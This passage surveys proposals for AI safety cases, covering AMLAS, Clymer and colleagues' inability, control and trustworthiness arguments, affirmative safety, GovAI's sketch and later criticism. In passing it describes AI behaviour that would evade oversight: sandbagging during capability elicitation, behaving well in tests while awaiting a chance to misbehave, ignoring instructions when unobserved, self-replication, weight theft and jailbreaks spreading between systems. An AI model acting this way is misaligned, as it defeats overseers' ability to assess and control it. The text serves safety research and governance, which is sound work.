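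Dobbe calls large language models "unsafe by design" because they are so complex and flexible that developers struggle to impose reasonable safety requirements on them. He does not mention safety cases. He warns that it would be naive to expect system safety methods to transfer easily to AI, but thinks they could help people decide whether to use AI for a task.

Hendrycks and Mazeika applied ideas from safety engineering to existential risk from AI in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They thought that writing on this risk tended to rely on "inchoate hazard analysis". Their paper introduced researchers to risk analysis and system safety, and included the X-Risk Sheets, the checklist that Koessler and Schuett later recommended. The sheets assess research projects, so a company would need something else to decide whether a particular model was safe to release.

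Barrett and colleagues tried to get good practices into standards. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) contains draft guidance on catastrophic risks that NIST could include in the first version of its AI Risk Management Framework or publish alongside it. They followed it with a standards profile in 2023.

### Safety cases for machine learning before 2023

In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), Hawkins, Paterson and other safety engineers at the University of York describe justified confidence in machine learning as "a core part of the safety case" for systems in areas such as healthcare, cars and manufacturing. One of them, Ibrahim Habli, also co-wrote the 2026 paper on frontier AI safety cases with Feakins.

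AMLAS consists of a set of safety case patterns and a six-stage process. The patterns are reusable outlines of arguments that a developer fills in for a particular component. They use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that shows how a claim about safety breaks down into smaller claims and the evidence for them. Developers follow the process while they build the component, so that they gather the evidence as they work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a machine learning component for a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. According to the paper, the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

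A simple calculation with invented figures shows why this works well for a pedestrian detector. Suppose the car is safe enough if the detector misses no more than one pedestrian in 1,000. At that rate, the probability of no misses in 3,000 independent tests would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A developer who sees no misses in 3,000 tests therefore has fairly good evidence that the detector meets the requirement. The safety case also has to explain why the tests resemble the roads the car will drive on. If all the test images show pedestrians in daylight, the argument does not cover driving at night.

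According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, AMLAS is for offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before anyone uses it. The safety requirements in AMLAS always concern the model's performance and robustness. A developer can state such requirements for a pedestrian detector because every test image either contains a pedestrian or does not. For a model that answers questions on any subject, it is unclear what the 3,000 tests should be, and many answers are not simply right or wrong.

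AMLAS was therefore not a ready-made method for GPT-4. But it shows that work on safety cases for machine learning had been published two years before the GovAI survey and review, so a lack of such work cannot explain why both left safety cases out.

### What to assess: a model or a system

A continuing dispute centres on the difference between a pedestrian detector and a general-purpose model. Safety engineers normally assess a system for a defined use. Feakins and colleagues quote a UK Ministry of Defence definition that requires a case that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Khlaaf and Dobbe apply the same principle to AI. In their view, asking whether a language model is safe in general is like asking whether an engine is safe without knowing whether it will go into a lawnmower or an aircraft.

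This position is strong because the same model can be dangerous in one system and acceptable in another. Suppose, in another invented example, that a model gets one drug dose in 10,000 wrong. A hospital that asks it for 50,000 doses a year can expect five wrong answers a year. If a pharmacist checks every answer and catches nine errors in ten, a wrong dose reaches a patient once every two years on average. An evaluation of the model alone would give the same error rate with or without the pharmacist.

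The developer of a general-purpose model has to decide whether to release it before knowing most of its uses, and cannot rely on users to stay within the intended ones. A carmaker can program a car to hand over control when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, but a chatbot accepts chemistry questions from both schools and terrorists. The most important uses for catastrophic misuse are those the developer never intended, which is a good reason to test the model itself for dangerous capabilities.

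Capability is only a rough proxy for risk, so assessing one cannot replace assessing the other. The Codex team found a workable compromise by assessing Codex as OpenAI offered it to customers through an online interface. This let the team consider request limits, filters and monitoring without knowing what each customer would do. Koessler and Schuett's proposal to use STPA before a training run follows the same logic at a stage when the model has no users.

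The dispute has continued since 2023. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, welcomes references to system safety in the report but contrasts the report's dominant understanding of safety with Leveson's. The criticism is fair when a developer treats test results as proof that a product is safe, but weaker when a developer open-sources a model and so has to consider what the model could do in any system someone might build around it.

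## How the safety case proposals of 2024 relate to the earlier work

Koessler and Schuett's July 2023 review left it to later research to determine how AGI companies should document the results of their risk assessments, whether and how they could share those results with researchers, auditors or governments, and how they should decide what level of risk to accept. Koessler and Schuett also warned that assessing a risk may be easier and cheaper than acting on the results. They argued that companies therefore need structures and processes to ensure that the results affect decisions, but the review did not describe any.

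In 2024, three groups of researchers proposed that AI developers write safety cases, or something very similar. Safety cases would largely solve the documentation problem. The review mentions traditional risk registers and newer tools such as model cards. A company can fill in either without explaining why the results make a model safe enough, whereas a safety case consists mainly of that explanation.

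Safety cases help less with the other questions. They give outsiders an argument to check, but someone still has to decide which outsiders may see it. They affect a decision only if the company or the law makes the decision depend on them. They also cannot settle how much risk is acceptable, because a developer needs a risk limit before it can argue that its system stays within that limit.

### Six steps and four kinds of argument

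The first proposal appeared in March 2024 as *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). It defines a safety case as a structured rationale that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. The developer estimates the probability of a catastrophe over a fixed period and argues that it is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. A catastrophe might mean thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The developer needs a new assessment to keep the system running after that period.

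Clymer and colleagues modelled their procedure on traditional methods such as failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). It has six steps:

1. The developer describes everything it plans to deploy, including the people involved. For OpenAI, this could mean millions of copies of GPT-4 and the contractors who review flagged outputs.
2. It replaces the vague claim that the system will not cause a catastrophe with specific outcomes to rule out. One is that the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, leave the company's servers.
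3. It justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that customers who can fine-tune the model will follow the terms of service.
4. It divides the system into smaller parts, such as one copy of the model and the filter that monitors it.
5. It assesses what each part could do alone.
6. It assesses what the parts could do together.

The last step matters because copies of a model can fail together. Clymer and colleagues discuss a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) that spreads between AI systems like a computer virus. A developer could argue that its systems have different vulnerabilities, or that it would quarantine the infected ones in time.

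For the individual parts, Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument, which they illustrate with a robber and a diamond. The robber might be an infant who cannot steal anything (inability), a prisoner in jail (control), or someone who does not steal (trustworthiness). The head of a security company might also vouch that the diamond is safe (deference). In the AI version, another AI system that has earned people's trust does the vouching. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four arguments in this order as AI becomes more powerful.

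An inability argument relies on dangerous capability evaluations. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model could not earn money and copy itself across the internet. Testing this directly would be dangerous, so the developer picks a safer task that the model would need to be able to do first, such as opening an account on a website for small paid jobs. Engineers then fine-tune the model on human demonstrations of the task. If the model still fails, it probably lacks the ability to earn money and copy itself.

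That conclusion holds only if the fine-tuning brings out whatever ability the model has, which a sufficiently advanced model might resist. The model must also not gain the ability after release, and the testers must be roughly as good as criminals at thinking of ways to misuse it. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend a margin of safety, in which the model also fails at much easier versions of the task.

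"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" rates 16 examples of arguments on how soon a developer could use them, how strong they could be, and whether they would work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three. Arguments that a model is trustworthy are especially difficult to make, because a model could behave well in tests while waiting for an opportunity to misbehave.

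Clymer and colleagues also recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, so that reviewers hear both sides as in a trial. They took the term from Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod accident. They were responding to Leveson's objection that safety arguments often leave out important considerations and that reviewers may not notice the omissions.

### Limits set by regulators

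Joshua Clymer and David Krueger also worked on the second proposal, *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024), which came out in June. It argues that a lack of clear evidence of danger is not enough to justify developing or deploying high-risk AI. Regulators would choose categories of risk and set a limit for each, and developers would have to show that they stayed below every limit.

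This leaves regulators to decide how much risk is acceptable. Wasil and colleagues list eight risk categories with limits they call illustrative. The limit is one in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for a widespread loss of control, and one in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They do not say whether a limit applies per year or over a model's lifetime. If the one in 100,000 limit applied to each model's lifetime and developers released 50 models a year, one year's models could together carry a risk of one in 2,000.

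The technical evidence could concern a model's outputs, its internals or its training. In one proposed test for detecting deception, developers receive a set of models that give identical outputs on the chosen inputs, but some have learned to disregard instructions when nobody is paying attention. The developers must identify the deceptive models using only tools that examine the models' internals. Wasil and colleagues concede that such tools had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

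Wasil and colleagues would also accept evidence about the organisation, including its information security, emergency plans and safety culture. Koessler and Schuett had listed safety culture among their open questions. Wasil and colleagues suggest following the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose assessments involve watching operations, interviewing staff and examining past decisions.

They draw on examples from nuclear power, electronics and spaceflight. They quote Richard Feynman's observation about the Challenger space shuttle that a known fault may cause a catastrophe next time even if it hasn't before, unless engineers completely understand it. By the same reasoning, a developer should treat a model's strange behaviour in tests as a warning even if it hasn't hurt anyone.

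### GovAI's proposal

The third proposal was the October 2024 GovAI paper whose definition of a safety case the first section used. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is that the yearly probability of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in 10 million. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event. The evidence is a report on how the developer identified the risks, experts' views on which capabilities would be dangerous, and the results of tests by the developer's staff and outsiders. The case allows for a certain amount of improvement after release, and the developer has to write a new case if the model improves more than that.

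A safety case depends on a risk limit that comes from elsewhere, and a developer with the same evidence could pass under one limit and fail under another. For a one-year deployment, Clymer and colleagues' example limit of 0.1% is 10,000 times as high as the limit in the GovAI sketch, for catastrophes of roughly similar size. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident with 1,000 deaths is 100 times stricter still. Buhl and colleagues say that regulators typically set the objectives where regulation requires safety cases. If developers choose their own objectives, reviewers should assess that choice.

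Buhl and colleagues also explain how safety cases would work with the frameworks that AI companies already had. A framework might allow a company to release any model below a certain capability threshold. To write a safety case, the company would have to show that the model is below the threshold and explain why models below it are safe enough. This would expose a company that had picked a threshold without considering how much risk remained below it.

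To make the results affect decisions, Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers commit not to deploy future generations of models unless a safety case has passed internal review. Different teams would write and review the case before senior management decides. The commitment would be fairly weak if the company could replace its reviewers or lower the standard, which is one reason to involve outsiders.

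Buhl and colleagues want developers to share their safety cases with governments and to consider giving edited versions to researchers and the public. A regulator would need to store the cases securely, since they would contain sensitive information. It would also need staff who understand both frontier AI and risk assessment, and might have to pay unusually high salaries to get them. Buhl and colleagues consider a capable reviewer essential because older industries found that, without one, errors and confirmation bias can seriously distort safety cases.

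Regulators could instead write specific rules, such as a list of compulsory tests, rather than require safety cases. Rules are easier for the public to scrutinise and often cheaper to follow, but they go out of date, and regulators know less about frontier AI than developers do. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases suit frontier AI better, because the technology changes quickly and only a few well-funded companies develop it. They add that regulators could turn the best practices from safety cases into rules for later models of similar capability.

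### A safety case for the cyberattack example

The AGI company in the running example had three controls to stop criminals from using its model in a serious cyberattack, and estimated that 0.02 attacks a year would succeed. Suppose its board will accept at most 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. (These figures are invented, like the rest of the example.) The estimate is a fifth of the limit, so a simple risk assessment might end there. To write a safety case, the company also has to explain what the estimate depends on.

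| Part of the case | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The model materially helps fewer than 0.1 serious cyberattacks a year | The three claims below |
| Scope | Customers can use this version only through the company's servers, and criminals make at most 20 serious attempts a year | Security audit, police and industry data |
| Claim 1 | An attempt succeeds only if all three controls fail | Diagram of the system |
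| Claim 2 | Each control fails in at most 10% of attempts | Separate tests of each control |
| Claim 3 | The controls fail independently | None so far |

Clymer and colleagues would call this a control argument. The audit matters because a criminal who stole the model's weights could run the model without the controls.

The original estimate already relied on the third claim, since the company multiplied the three failure rates, but nobody had to defend the claim until the company wrote it down. A reviewer who asks for evidence may discover that the controls share a weakness, because the company tested them all against the same list of known attacks. If 1% of attempts exploit this weakness, the expected rate is 0.22 a year, more than twice the limit, so the case fails.

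The company does not need perfect independence, however. With 20 attempts a year, it stays within the limit as long as all three controls fail together in less than 0.1 / 20 = 0.5% of attempts. It could therefore replace the third claim with this weaker claim, which it can test directly.

Suppose the company hires an outside team to invent new attacks and try each one against all three controls at once. If the true failure rate were 0.5%, the chance of no successes in 600 independent attempts would be 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%, so seeing none would be fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. With the shared weakness, the team could expect six or seven successes. Even with fully independent controls, at least one attack would succeed about 45% of the time, so the company might prefer a longer test that allows for a few successes.

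These calculations assume that the team's attacks resemble the ones criminals will use. If the team is less inventive than the criminals, its 600 failures could be falsely reassuring. The company also has to keep counting attempts after release. If there were 40 a year, a joint failure rate of 0.5% would produce 0.2 successful attacks a year, and the company would need stronger controls or better evidence.

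A careful bow tie analysis could also have found the shared weakness. But the safety case requires the company to give a reviewer a reason to believe in independence, even if its own staff never thought to question it. The board chose the figure of one such attack every ten years, and nothing in the table shows that this rate is acceptable.

### What the proposals took from the 2023 papers

The 2023 papers and the 2024 proposals have citations and people in common, as the table shows.

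| Proposal | Cites the survey | Cites the review | People in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Yes | Yes | The survey team thanked Clymer for suggestions. Siméon Campos commented on both the review and the proposal. |
| Wasil and colleagues | No | No | Akash Wasil and Campos, two of the authors, had commented on the review. |
| Buhl and colleagues | No | Yes | Koessler and Schuett wrote the review. Schuett and Markus Anderljung worked on the survey. |

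The clearest link is in the introduction to Clymer and colleagues' paper. They cite both 2023 papers as examples of researchers calling on developers to provide evidence that their systems are safe. They then point out that nobody had explained in detail what this evidence should look like, which their paper was meant to do. Their reading of the 2023 papers is generous, since those papers mainly recommended that companies assess and manage risks. The survey's statement on open-sourcing came closest to demanding evidence of safety.

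Buhl and colleagues cite the review only once, although two of them had written it the year before. They use it to support the point that many known risk assessment techniques are difficult to apply to frontier AI, because nobody fully understands how the systems work and people can use them for almost anything.

The proposals took their structure from sources other than the ten techniques. Clymer and colleagues' main model was FMEA, a technique that Koessler and Schuett had rejected. They took their diagrams from British safety case practice and their example of a risk matrix from civil aviation. They cite a 2016 study by Sujan, Habli and others on the use of safety cases in six British industries, as do Buhl and colleagues. The citations lead back to the British tradition that began with nuclear power. Neither group cites the University of York's 2021 method for machine learning safety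 cases, but Buhl and colleagues do cite 2021 templates for autonomous systems, which Heidy Khlaaf co-wrote two years before her critique of AI risk assessment.

The overlap in people shows that the later researchers knew the earlier work, but it doesn't show what they took from it. Wasil and Campos had read a draft of the review and may have taken ideas from it without citing it, or they may have reached their proposal independently. Three months after Clymer and colleagues published their proposal, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung had suggested in their June 2024 paper on risk thresholds that a developer could explain its risk estimates in a safety case. The GovAI researchers may have arrived at safety cases through their own work on risk, or taken up an idea that others were already discussing.

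Resemblance is even weaker evidence of influence. The GovAI sketch includes a risk taxonomy and a consultation of experts, both of which the review had recommended, but almost any risk manager would include them. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) cites both the review and Clymer and colleagues' paper, which suggests that its writers found both relevant to AI safety but doesn't indicate whether one led to the other.

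Two other developments could explain the 2024 proposals even if GovAI had never published its review. Lawmakers were starting to ask for something similar. Clymer and colleagues mention a California bill under which developers would make a "positive safety determination", a requirement they found too vague. Companies' safety frameworks also already depended on unstated arguments. Anthropic, for example, had promised to secure its models' weights once the models could survive and replicate on the internet. Clymer and colleagues spell out the reasoning behind such a rule: the systems are probably safe if they cannot replicate, or if the company has secured their weights and monitors them well enough.

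The format may also have helped. A safety case is mostly written argument, so a director or an official can follow its outline without learning to read a fault tree. Developers can also choose their own methods, which suits a field that has not settled on any.

Most likely, the 2023 papers helped create a demand for evidence of safety, and several people involved in them later proposed safety cases as a way to present it. The idea of a safety case came from the older industries, but not through those papers.

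### Use and criticism since 2024

By 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had included safety cases in their safety frameworks, according to Feakins and colleagues. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have built on Clymer and colleagues' categories. Their drafts include an argument that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks and another that a developer could control an untrustworthy model. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, defines "safety case" using the proposals by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues.

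Feakins and colleagues think much of this work reflects a misunderstanding of the safety cases it borrowed from other industries. One of them is Ibrahim Habli, who co-wrote the 2016 study that Clymer and Buhl and their colleagues cite. Feakins and colleagues argue that the main reason to use safety cases for AI is their record in those industries, and that this reason no longer applies if AI researchers keep the name but drop the methods.

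Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases start too late. In older industries, engineers begin the case with the design and maintain it until the system is retired, whereas Clymer and colleagues focus on the decision to deploy a finished system. Feakins and colleagues reply that an aircraft is safe to fly because of the engineering decisions behind it, not just because it didn't crash in tests. For AI, those decisions could include leaving dangerous material out of the training data, or not building a model whose reasoning people cannot follow.

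This is a good criticism of the March 2024 proposal. In the cyberattack example, the company could have designed its controls to have different weaknesses, instead of discovering a shared weakness just before release. The criticism applies less to Buhl and colleagues, who advise developers to sketch the safety case when planning a training run and keep updating it after deployment. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this advice but think the discussion is too brief.

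They also object that some AI safety cases attach evidence directly to a claim, such as the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without an argument to connect them. The company in the example would make the same mistake if it attached its test results to the claim of independence without explaining why they supported it.

Their objection to risk cases is less convincing. They point out that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. But Clymer and colleagues reported Haddon-Cave's proposal correctly and chose to adapt it. The Ministry's decision is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a second document challenging the safety case would be useless for AI, where few reviewers have any experience and a developer has strong reasons to favour its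 own case.

Clymer and colleagues want regulators to turn guidelines for safety cases into fixed standards where possible, but Feakins and colleagues say this would defeat the purpose of safety cases, which is to let developers make arguments that fit their own systems. Both positions have some merit. Regulators could easily set the wrong standard while the technology is changing, but without any fixed requirements, they might accept very different levels of safety from different developers.

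Some AI researchers doubt that safety cases are worth writing. Feakins and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt, who had given feedback on the March 2024 proposal, as arguing that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant to gather evidence about risk throughout development. That reply holds only if the developer is willing to report evidence against its own system. A team that has to reach a favourable conclusion before a release date has a reason to stop gathering evidence once it has enough to support that conclusion.

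Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to be somewhat experimental. They wanted developers to start writing them anyway, because practice would improve the methods, but advised decision-makers not to rely on them until the methods were more robust.
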